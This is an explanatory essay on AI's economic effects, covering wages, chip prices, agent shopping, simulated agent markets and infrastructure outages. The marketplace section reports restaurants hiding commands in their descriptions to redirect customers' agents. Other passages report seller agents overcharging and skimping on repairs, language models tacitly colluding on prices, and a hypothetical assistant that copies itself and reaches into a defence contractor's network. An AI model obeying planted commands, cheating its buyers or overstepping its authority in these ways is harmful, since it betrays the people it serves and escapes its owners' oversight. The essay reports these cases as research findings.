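Redistribution also takes political power, and Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI firms could gain an overwhelming amount of it. Workers who can still cause a 29 per cent loss by striking have much more leverage to demand a share of the machines' earnings than workers who can cause a 0.5 per cent loss. Redistribution would therefore be easier to arrange before people need it.

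### American jobs and pay in late 2026

AI agents have become much better at paid work over the past year. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for the company's newest public model. The test covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer, and a client would still have to find out which results were bad.

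American unemployment has not risen so far. The rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but they had added an average of 70,000 a month over the year, against 9,700 in 2025. The unemployment rate somewhat understates the weakness of the job market because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force shrank by a million in a year. The Los Angeles Times attributes the smaller supply of workers to retirement and the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. This smaller supply could be hiding a fall in demand for workers.

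Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Such counts may be too high, because firms may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because firms may not replace people who leave. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend.

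The data-centre building boom fits Restrepo's prediction that workers will earn temporary premiums for jobs machines cannot yet do. Spending on data-centre construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the pace a year earlier, according to the Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Construction workers on these sites earn about 32 per cent more than those on other projects, Lichtenberg reports. If robots become able to wire buildings, or the boom ends, the premium will probably disappear.

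Pay in general has been weak for a time of such low unemployment. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose by 3 per cent in the year to November, while prices rose by 3.7 per cent. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose 1.0 per cent faster than prices in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent. Pay has lagged behind output, as it would in the early stages of Restrepo's scenario, but the lag has other possible causes.

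The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that labour's share of output was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Fortune (2026) gave the share a year earlier as 53.8 per cent. This measure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 per cent of GDP. It is lower than the 60 per cent share for the whole economy partly because it leaves out government, where pay makes up most of the measured output.

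A fall of 0.8 points in a year is small, and revisions can be nearly as large. The Bureau must have since raised the 52.9 per cent that GDN Online reported for the second quarter of 2026, or the third quarter would not be the record low. The decline began decades before modern AI, and GDN Online attributes it to causes such as weaker unions and globalisation. AI may have added to the decline recently, but the share would be much the same today if it had not.

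Growth is a clearer guide to which of Korinek and Suh's scenarios fits best. In their AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. American business output grew by 2.3 per cent in the year to the third quarter, close to business as usual, and productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947. But wages also rise at first in the baseline AGI scenario, so several years of rising wages would not rule it out.

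### Memory chips and cheap phones

Phones and data centres need memory chips from the same manufacturers, and new factories take years to build. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that long-term supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 per cent more in 2026 than in 2025, and smartphone shipments to fall by about 14 per cent. It expects the number of phones sold for under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

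This is a small, real case of companies outbidding people for chips to use in their machines, though partly to serve the same people who want phones. Buyers with little money lose the most, and many of the two billion people still offline would need a cheap phone to get online. A higher wage in dollars would not help them if it bought less of what they needed.

Memory should get cheaper again once manufacturers have built more factories. Korinek expects lasting scarcity only in things that nobody can make more of, such as land and some minerals. He thinks housing, energy and food could become more expensive relative to wages even while computers and robots become cheaper. Electricity falls in between, because people can build more power stations, but these need sites, fuel or minerals.

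In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, adding a resource in fixed supply that receives a tenth of all income changes the wage forecast considerably. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years people are no scarcer than machines, although some tasks always need people. After that, each tenfold increase in the combined number of machines and workers cuts wages by about 21 per cent (10⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 0.79), until machines earn too little to be worth building.

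Restrepo accepts that his proof about wages fails if people have to compete with machines for land and energy, because workers who withdrew to produce things the old way would need both. He replies that AGI would help to expand their supply, and that wages and rents combined would still rise, since people own the land as well as their labour. That is true of people as a whole, but tenants who own only their labour would pay higher rents without receiving any.

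## Machines as buyers and sellers

People have some influence over what the economy makes through their spending. In the fifth step of the chain, that influence weakens because software does the buying as well as the selling. Retailers call the early form of this "agentic commerce", in which an AI agent finds a product for a shopper, fills in the address and card details, and places the order.

### One purchase from start to finish

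Suppose Priya asks a shopping agent for a quiet dishwasher under $600. Most of her influence over the purchase comes from that one request, and she can lose some of it at every stage.

1. Instruction: The agent has to decide what "quiet" means. If Priya forgets to mention that the gap in her kitchen is narrow, the width counts for nothing unless the agent asks.
2. Search: The agent sees only the shops that admit it and the products its search returns. Priya won't miss a model she never hears about, so the search works like the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe.
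3. Choice: The agent weighs price against noise on her behalf, and may negotiate with a seller's agent that has the opposite aim.
4. Payment: Priya can approve the order herself, or she can let the agent pay. Only if she lets it pay has she delegated the decision.
5. Dispute: If the dishwasher turns out to be loud, Priya may have to show that the agent departed from her request, which is hard when the request was vague.

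Who pays for an AI agent's mistake depends on the shop and the payment method. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that Target's terms treat anything an agent buys as authorised by the shopper. Best Buy also makes customers responsible, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox*, while American Express covers some charges caused by an agent's error. The payments company Stripe protects some purchases made through its digital wallet, Link.

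AI shopping agents often make mistakes. iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) describes a Visa test in which 22 agents each made 15 purchases, of a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57 per cent of the attempts produced a purchase that met the user's need. NDTV Profit adds that in more than half of the failures, the agent bought something that did not match the stated requirements. Agents therefore bought the wrong product in more than a fifth of all attempts (over half of the 43 per cent that failed).

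### A simulated market of restaurants

Shoppers could also do better with an agent than on their own, because an agent can ask dozens of sellers about details that no website lists. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) tested this in a simulated market where every customer and business had its own agent. In one version, 100 customers each wanted certain dishes and amenities, such as parking or live music, and 300 restaurants competed for their orders. The customers' agents could search, ask questions and pay, while the restaurants' agents could answer and make offers.

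The researchers measured each customer's gain as

gain = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the restaurant meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price of the dishes. If a customer wants tacos and parking, and the tacos cost $12 on average, the order is worth $24 to her. She gains $14 by paying $10 at a restaurant with parking, and loses the whole $10 at one without.

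When the search tool returned the three best matches to each agent, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. With keyword search, the leading companies' models did worse, but still better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored amenities.

The agents made worse choices when searches returned more results. When a search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that, with longer lists, agents talked to more unsuitable restaurants, whose offers then arrived first.

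Agents accepted the first offer in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and the third in almost none, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A restaurant in such a market gains more by answering sooner than by cooking better or charging less, much as speed gives firms an advantage in high-speed share trading.

Some restaurants also tried to cheat by inventing awards and reviews, warning of food poisoning at their competitors, or hiding commands in their descriptions that told customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, while hidden commands often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models. But in some of the tests, Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time without comparing prices.

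The agents ran on 2025 models and could not learn from one order to the next, so newer ones may do better. The leading models chose almost evenly among identical restaurants in a list of search results, which suggests that a marketplace might remove much of the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a minute and showing them all together.

### When the seller knows more

A driver who takes her car to a garage often can't tell, even afterwards, whether it needed the repair she paid for. Economists call such services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play a credence-goods game that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had run with human subjects in a 2011 experiment.

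Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. A thorough repair costs the seller 6 and fixes both kinds, while a cheap one costs 2 and fixes only small problems. A buyer whose problem goes away receives 10 minus the price. A buyer who stays out of the market receives 1.6.

Buyers can work out whom to trust from the prices. If a seller charges 3 for the cheap repair and 7 for the thorough one, it earns 1 either way and has no reason to cheat. In one version, where buyers could see which repair they got and each market lasted a single round, sellers with no stated goal charged about 4 and 7. They earned 2 on the cheap repair and 1 on the thorough one, so always choosing the cheap repair was most profitable. A buyer who anticipated this would expect 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 and stay away, but every buyer agent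 bought.

The table compares agents with people over 16 rounds, in markets where buyers could not recognise a seller from one round to the next.

| | Human subjects | Agents, sellers with no stated goal | Agents, sellers told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big problems given only the cheap repair | 73% | 99.8% | 2% |
| The same, if buyers see which repair they got | 53% | 100% | 0.2% |
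| Possible gains from trade achieved | 13% | 47% | 89% |
| The same, if buyers see which repair they got | 34% | 9% | 75% |
| Buyers per active seller | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

The shares of possible gains are comparable only within a column, because a human seller without customers still earned 1.6 a round, while a seller agent without customers earned nothing. Letting buyers see the repair helped people but badly hurt agents when the sellers had no stated goal. Consumer protection that works for human shoppers may therefore fail for their agents. A stricter rule, which made sellers liable for fixing the problem, did better. In the single-round version, every buyer agent entered the market and no big problem went unsolved, though sellers without a fairness or welfare goal still overcharged.

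The buyer agents mostly chose low prices, so they clustered around one seller. Their choices left sellers' honesty up to whoever wrote the sellers' instructions. When repairs were not visible, sellers told to be fair earned roughly nothing per round, while sellers with no stated goal earned about 2, so an owner had good reason not to ask for fairness. When repairs were visible, sellers told to be fair earned slightly more than those with no stated goal (0.85 against 0.69). A rule that makes repairs visible can make honesty more profitable even where buyers don't know how to look for it.

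### Agents that work for other agents

Agents may also hire one another, and a few might end up with all the work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance platform where agents bid for jobs, train and build reputations. A person can do only so many jobs at once, but an agent can run many copies of itself, so one with a good reputation can accept every job it is offered. Concentration, measured by the Gini coefficient (0 if everyone gets the same, approaching 1 if one participant gets everything), was 0.70 with one type of job. It was 0.24 with 64 types, because agents could build separate reputations in separate niches.

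Those 100 agents acted at random, so the concentration came from the platform's rules rather than the agents' strategies. In a second test, eight language models competed with two simple programs. The two most successful models won 15 and 14 per cent of the work, compared with the 10 per cent each agent would have had if the work had been shared equally. But each agent could take only three of the 16 jobs in a round, or about 19 per cent, so this test could hardly have produced a monopoly.

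The platform's rules also affected pay. Across several versions of the market, winning bids in the later rounds averaged 71 per cent of the client's budget when bids were secret and 61 per cent when agents could see earlier winning prices. Agents have no living costs, and a human freelancer on such a platform would have to match their prices.

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) found less inequality among 25 agents when they bought and sold tasks, such as data analysis and document editing, than when each did its own work. The Gini coefficient for wealth was 0.33 with trade and 0.42 without, and trade raised the net value of each completed task by 58 per cent. But the buying agents judged middling work poorly and underpaid for 14 per cent of the acceptable work, so an agent's owner could lose income without anyone intending to cheat her.

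Giving everyone a personal agent may also be worse for the group than sharing one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in four simulated settings with shared resources, and the separate agents produced worse group outcomes. This resembles the delivery companies' dilemma. If ten fishing boats each have an agent that tries to maximise that boat's catch, they may empty the lake, whereas a shared agent could ration the fish. But whoever controlled the shared agent would decide how much each boat could catch.

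### Software that learns to keep prices high

Sellers' software can also reduce competition without any agreement between the sellers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated firms whose programs tried out prices and tracked which ones earned most, given the prices in the previous round. The programs could not communicate and nobody told them to co-operate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

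This punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, just as the threat of retaliation could restrain the two delivery companies. Those companies might not notice that a rival had delegated, but online prices are public, and if a rival's software responds within a minute, a seller has hardly any time to profit from a price cut. Fast price matching can therefore keep prices high, even though it looks like fierce competition.

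The programs needed hundreds of thousands of simulated rounds to learn this, far more than a shop that changes its prices daily could provide. Language models may need fewer, because they have already learned something about pricing in training. Erlei and Meub cite two studies, by Fish and colleagues (2024) and Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in which language models tacitly colluded, keeping prices high without an explicit agreement. But language models started price wars in a study cited by Chiu and colleagues, and the sellers in the repair game mostly charged less than human sellers had.

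Competition law chiefly forbids agreements, so it has trouble with programs that reach the same result separately. In August 2025 a US appeals court rejected a claim about Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, holding that the licences did not by themselves unlawfully restrain trade. The US Justice Department had a stronger argument against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, because it accused the company of using landlords' confidential data to advise their competitors. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current private data in this way. Both cases concerned a supplier that rival firms shared, so neither settled what to do about separate programs that learn to punish each other's discounts.

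### How much agents bought in November 2026

Agents now buy from many retailers but account for very few purchases. Coin-Turk reports that the fraud prevention company Accertify found agent orders at 55 per cent of the retailers it examined over the Black Friday period, but that those orders made up well under 1 per cent of all purchases. Shoppers spent about $20 million through agents using Stripe's Link between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a New York Times report that ENTER.CO (2026) summarises. Stripe had processed $40 billion in total payments in the same period of 2025, about 2,000 times as much. Link carries only part of the agent purchases that Stripe handles, so agents' true share of Stripe's payments is somewhat higher.

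Growth in agent purchases looks large because agents bought almost nothing a year ago. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud prevention firm's network of merchants, counted 197 times as many agent orders between 26 and 30 November as in the 2025 peak season. Coin-Turk gives Forter's figure as 115 times, but for Thursday to Sunday only. If agents made 1 per cent of purchases this year, which is more than Accertify found, 197-fold growth would mean they made about one in 20,000 last year.

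Stripe's chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi, reported that agents' spending through Link rose 95 per cent from the previous Friday to Black Friday, and that a third of that day's users were buying through an agent for the first time. US online retail spending rose 245 per cent over the same week, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion a day, according to Adobe. Agents' share of shopping therefore probably fell on Black Friday, although some of the spending through Link is not retail.

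Estimates differ on how much agents spend per order. Forter puts the average agent order at $218, against $98 for purchases people make directly. The consulting firm Bain, cited by iProUP, estimates that agents account for 0.4 per cent of online transactions worldwide and 0.2 per cent of their value, which would make their orders half the size of the average online order. Forter's figures cover only its own merchants, and those that attract agents may sell more expensive goods.

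The research firm eMarketer does not expect the sums to become large soon. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites its forecast that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales in 2026 and $1.76 billion in 2028. Growth of about 11 per cent a year seems low for a market that multiplied so quickly in the past year.

AI has much more influence over what people buy when they make the payment themselves. The software company Salesforce predicted that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of the $357 billion that shoppers worldwide would spend online in Cyber Week, about a fifth, according to Digiday. Salesforce sells AI tools to retailers, and "influence" is a loose term that can include a product recommendation. But the estimate reflects AI's control over product search, which a count of the purchases AI completes would leave out.

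Payments between programs are the closest machines have come so far to trading among themselves. The data firm Allium counted 68.3 million payments by agents on blockchains (shared digital ledgers) in the third quarter of 2026. The payments totaled $3.7 million, or about five cents each.

### Shoppers and shops that refuse

Most people who use AI to shop still want to make the payment themselves. In Visa's survey of American adults, 54 per cent had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 per cent trusted it to make payments for them. Wahba (2026) also reports this gap in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*. Accertify found that 8 per cent of consumers had let an agent buy something and 73 per cent were unwilling to give one their card details. Salesforce also put the share who had bought through an agent at about 8 per cent, according to KTVU's *Black Friday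 online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*.

Survey results on whether people would let an AI agent shop for them depend heavily on the question. PYMNTS reports that only 6 per cent would let an agent buy on its own, while the identity company Okta found 31 per cent at least fairly likely to let one complete a purchase without reviewing it. Among early adopters, Okta's figure was 62 per cent. Trust may rise with use, as it seems to have done among software developers, or people who already trusted agents may have tried them first. The companies behind these surveys all sell payments, identity checks or data to the industry, so they benefit from research that presents a lack of trust as the remaining obstacle.

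Some shops refuse agents outright. Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse in September 2026, and had already stopped Elon Musk's Grok Bot from placing orders. It is also suing the startup Perplexity for allegedly hiding automated shopping by its browser. EBay, United Airlines and Kohl's restrict or block some agent activity, and Gap and Coach let agents look but not buy, NDTV Profit reports. JPMorgan Chase has restricted outside agents from operating on customers' accounts, citing security.

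Fraud is a risk, but Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It earned $20 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, and shoppers who send an agent see fewer adverts. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said the company might work with outside agents on suitable commercial terms, and it is reportedly reconsidering the ban on Muse. A contract between two large companies may therefore determine which dishwashers Priya's agent can find. Walmart has already reached such a deal with Meta.

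### Spending caps and proof of identity

The simplest protection is a limit on what an agent can spend. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, and Stripe's Link can issue a single-purchase virtual card. A cap limits the cost of a mistake, just as a position limit would have limited Knight Capital's losses. But it doesn't improve the agent's choices, and an agent can always pick the advertiser's brand of coffee for years without exceeding a $50 cap.

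If an agent does harm, the victim first has to find out whose agent it was. This is harder than identifying a person, because agents can copy themselves, split up a task and vanish when they finish. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents to speed up the Wi-Fi. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the agents have connected the house to a defence contractor's network. No agent admits to authorising this, and some no longer exist.

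Arbel and colleagues propose digital credentials that list what each agent may do. An AI assistant could let one copy of itself read the network settings and another spend up to $100. Each copy would have to present its credential before acting, and the other party's computer would reject any action the credential didn't allow. Investigators could trace any action to a registered owner. Much of the technology exists, since companies already give their employees different levels of access to shared software, and firms such as Visa and Cloudflare are building ways for agents to identify themselves.

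The information a credential reveals can affect how agents trade. When Liu and colleagues showed their trading agents which company's model they were dealing with, the agents mostly chose others using the same company's models, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as hoped. Arbel and colleagues' credential would show the agent's authority and keep the name of the person behind it private unless investigators needed it. An agent could in principle still guess its counterpart's model from how the counterpart writes.

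### An economy kept partly apart

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, suggests giving agents markets of their own. It describes agent economies by how they arise and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect people outside. The paper predicts that a highly permeable economy will emerge by accident unless someone designs an alternative, and warns that a crash among agents could then spread to the human economy, as the flash crash of 2010 threatened to do.

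One barrier would be a special currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Suppose two people's agents both want the same holiday flat. The agent that gives way receives credits from the other, and can spend them later on something its owner cares about more. If the currency collapsed, people would lose credits but not their savings.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose giving every user the same number of credits, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Agents would use the credits to bid for shared resources such as computing time, and the result would be fair if no user preferred another's purchases and leftover credits to their own. But even with equal budgets, a more capable agent tends to negotiate a better deal, and the researchers expect this advantage to matter more if agents bargain constantly at high speed.

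A completely sealed economy would be useless, as they admit, because people want real flats and real dishwashers. The protection therefore depends on the points of exchange with the outside economy. No single firm can keep those closed, because a company that let its agents trade directly in dollars would win customers from one that didn't, so this remedy needs a rule that applies to all firms.

### Companies run by AI

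Credentials trace an agent to its owner, who may have had no way of preventing the harm. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to act on the agents as well. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its managers would need its money and compute to pursue their goals, so a fine would deter them whether or not they feel anything. The managers would also have a reason to check the agents they hire, since an A-corp that hired carelessly would lose its assets and eventually close.

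Voluntary registration would not be enough, because a pedestrian hit by a driverless van never chose to deal with its operator. Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require agents that act in public to do so through an A-corp, and businesses to check that they do. By default, owners would risk only what they had invested, so a thinly funded A-corp might take risks at other people's expense, as with the delivery company that couldn't pay a claim of 500 million. A minimum reserve would reduce the need for courts to make owners pay, which they can sometimes do when a company has too little capital.

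The main objection is that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They would make it lawful and convenient for AI systems to manage property, and those best at accumulating it would survive. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the money from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could bar A-corps from critical sectors, tax them, and share out the proceeds.

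How well taxation would work depends on the rate. Suppose A-corps start with 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvest everything, growing by 15 per cent a year while other wealth grows by 3 per cent. They would hold half of all wealth after about 42 years. If the state took 5 per cent of their assets every year and spent the money, they would reach half after about 78 years. Stopping their share from growing would take a rate of about 10.4 per cent a year.

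People would still own all of that wealth on paper and could vote for the higher tax rate. An owner could also withdraw her A-corp's assets and close it. But an owner who lives on its dividends has reason to oppose the tax and keep the company open.

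## Infrastructure that people can no longer run by hand

The owner of an A-corp can close it and lose only her dividends, but the manager of a hospital or an electricity grid cannot shut it down without people suffering within hours. The sixth step of the chain holds if services like these can no longer run without their software.

### The argument that Joy quoted

The best-known version of this argument appeared in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay that Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published in Wired (2000). The key passage is not Joy's own. He found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was quoting the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician whose bombs killed three people. Joy condemned the murders but thought the reasoning deserved an answer. It has three premises:

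1. People let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results.
2. The decisions that keep society running eventually become too complex for people to make intelligently.
3. People come to depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

Kaczynski concluded that the machines would then be in effective control. He also described a future in which people keep control, but a tiny elite runs the large systems and everyone else controls only things like a car or a personal computer.

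The first premise is often true, although competition can push firms to delegate even when the results are worse. The other two are harder to judge in normal times, because nobody switches off a hospital's computers as an experiment. Accidental outages are the best available test of them.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A city cannot function without its water pumps, but its engineers can change the pressure or replace the pumps one at a time. The machines would be in control only if people were unable to correct or replace them as well as unable to stop them.

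### How a fallback disappears

Organisations rarely decide to abolish manual working. Suppose an ambulance service takes 180 calls an hour and each dispatcher can handle 9 on paper, so the service employs 20 dispatchers. At first the software only suggests the nearest ambulance. If the software fails, the dispatchers carry on much as before.

Later the software does most of the dispatching and each dispatcher can handle 30 calls an hour, so the service needs only six people. If the software fails now, the six can handle 54 calls an hour using paper, 30 per cent of the total. Some years later, half of the six have never worked with paper, and the group can handle only 15 per cent.

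Each cut saves money. Keeping the other 14 dispatchers at $60,000 each would cost $840,000 a year. If the software fails for one day every five years, the service would pay $4.2 million for each day it needed them. A manager with a tight budget will probably let them go, especially since her accounts don't include the harm to callers who wait for an ambulance that day.

She may also count on help from neighbouring services, which is sensible as long as their software is still working.

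### Ten hospitals and one supplier

In a common-mode failure, many systems fail at once because they rely on the same component or supplier. For example, ten hospitals might be able to cover for one another as long as no more than three lose their computers on the same day. The table compares hospitals that each have a separate system with hospitals that all rely on a single supplier, whose failure stops all ten systems.

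| | Ten separate systems | One supplier, equally reliable | One supplier, 100 times as reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given hospital's system fails on a given day | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Days on which at least one hospital is down | 35 a year | 3.7 a year | 1 in 27 years |
| Days on which four or more are down | 1 in about 1,400 years | 3.7 a year | 1 in 27 years |
| Days on which all ten are down | Practically never (a chance of 10⁻²⁰ a day) | 3.7 a year | 1 in 27 years |

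Big suppliers are usually more reliable than a hospital's own computer room, so the last column is the realistic one. Every hospital gains by joining, since its system then fails a hundred times less often. But the region now faces a crisis every 27 years instead of every 1,400, and most of the staff who coped with one crisis will have retired by the next.

Even if each hospital has its own system, all ten go down together about once every 1,000 days if a tenth of the failures come from one shared part. Reliability engineers call this shared fraction the beta factor and try hard to keep it small.

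### A faulty security update, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack, and sends it new detection rules several times a day. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), a rule sent at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 made Windows crash, and the company corrected it at 05:27.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of rule that was defined with 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20. Every test had used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st input, so the program had never needed to look for the missing value. When the new rule did need it, the program read past the end of its list and crashed the operating system. A separate checking program had approved the rule because it assumed that all 21 inputs would be supplied.

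Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was under 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* monitored hospitals' internet addresses and found downtime at 759 American hospitals, with disruptions in nearly 1,100 of their services. About 59 per cent of these services were non-clinical or impossible to classify, so the count doesn't show how many patients were harmed.

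CrowdStrike stopped the bad update in 78 minutes, but the repair took far longer. Its Falcon software loads early in a computer's start-up, so many machines crashed at every restart before they could fetch the correction. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* describes how someone had to fix each of these machines by hand unless the organisation's technicians could automate the job. Fixing 8.5 million machines at 15 minutes each would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for 1,000 people. By 29 July the number of Windows machines online with Falcon was back to about 99 per cent of its usual level.

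People regained control because technicians could still reach the machines. CrowdStrike has since given customers more control than they had before by letting them choose when and where to install its rules. It also releases the rules in stages, so that a bad one reaches a few machines first. Before these changes, customers had in effect let CrowdStrike decide to change their most important computers several times a day.

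### An empty address record, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, its data centres in northern Virginia lost the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* is an unusually frank account of what followed.

One program plans where to send DynamoDB's traffic, and three copies of a second program put the plans into effect. The copies run in separate locations so that the failure of one does no harm. That night, one copy was running very late and overwrote a newer plan with an old one. A second copy, cleaning up, then deleted the old plan, which left the database with no address and blocked every later update. All three copies had the same flaw, so having three didn't help.

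The automation could not repair this, so AWS's engineers had to do it by hand. They found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. By then, another system had lost track of which physical servers it managed. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once, ran out of time, and queued the work again. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. the engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 it was working. Later that morning they switched off an automatic check that kept removing healthy equipment. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, and ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack and Snapchat among the services it affected.

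The incident counts against Kaczynski's premises. The engineers understood a very complex system well enough to repair it within hours, partly by improvising. AWS then disabled the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix it, so switching it off was plainly not suicide.

AWS's customers were in a weaker position. Those with copies of their data in other regions could use them, but Akamai, which sells competing services, points out that many firms' manual procedures for switching over relied on AWS tools that were also down. Call centres that ran on AWS's telephone service gave callers busy tones or silence. For several hours, customers couldn't open a support request.

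### Email and air traffic, November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed at 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 and stayed unreliable until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a defect in its gateway servers, which handle incoming connections. An update in July had introduced the defect, which had no noticeable effect for more than three months. It caused the outage when three ordinary conditions coincided: part of the capacity was offline, Teams traffic had moved onto the same gateways, and North America was at its daily peak.

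Microsoft's automatic recovery made the outage worse by sending each frozen server's work to the others. With 14 per cent of servers offline, each remaining server carries about 1.16 times its usual load, and with 80 per cent frozen, each carries five times. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that over 80 per cent of the gateway's servers stopped responding in under two hours, and that a barrier meant to keep the failure in one part of the network also failed. Microsoft's usual tools couldn't quickly undo a months-old change. Engineers had to restart each server, patch it and restart it again, and the waiting traffic kept overwhelming servers as they came back.

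El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that Microsoft found no business messages permanently lost. Email that can't get through waits in a queue, which is an old and useful fallback. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* reports that some British police forces could not receive online crime reports and asked people to telephone. It also cites an estimate of $300 million to $500 million in insured losses. Telephoning worked because the lines did not run through Microsoft's gateways. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* reports that Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, which amounts to reducing its beta factor.

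A few hours after the email outage ended, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped takeoffs across the United States. According to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026), this was only the second nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The trouble started with a single router in Arkansas. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the head of the FAA told Congress a contractor's technician had forced through an installation without knowing that the fibre-optic line had a fault, which flooded the backup copper line with messages. The contractor, L3Harris, put more weight on an incompatibility between two kinds of router.

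MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the flood reached 17 of the 22 centres that manage high-altitude traffic, and that flights resumed after nearly five hours, once L3Harris had cut off two sites. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began. According to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, controllers and pilots brought them down using the radar and radio that still worked.

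The fallback of working with less let people land everyone safely, but it could not keep the airlines running. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. Kaczynski's third premise fails for air travel, since a country can survive an evening without it. It would be much closer to true of a water supply or an intensive care ward.

### Where AI advises and where it acts

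Ordinary software and equipment caused all four failures. Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause of its outage. CrowdStrike's product includes AI models, but the faulty rule was separate from them. The FAA had recently begun to introduce an AI-enhanced tool called SMART, but the tool's maker denied any connection with the ground stop, according to HeadTopics' *Nationwide Aviation Ground Stop Ends After Outages Paralyze U.S. Air Traffic* (2026). So the sixth step does not require AI, but AI matters because it may take over the decisions that people still make.

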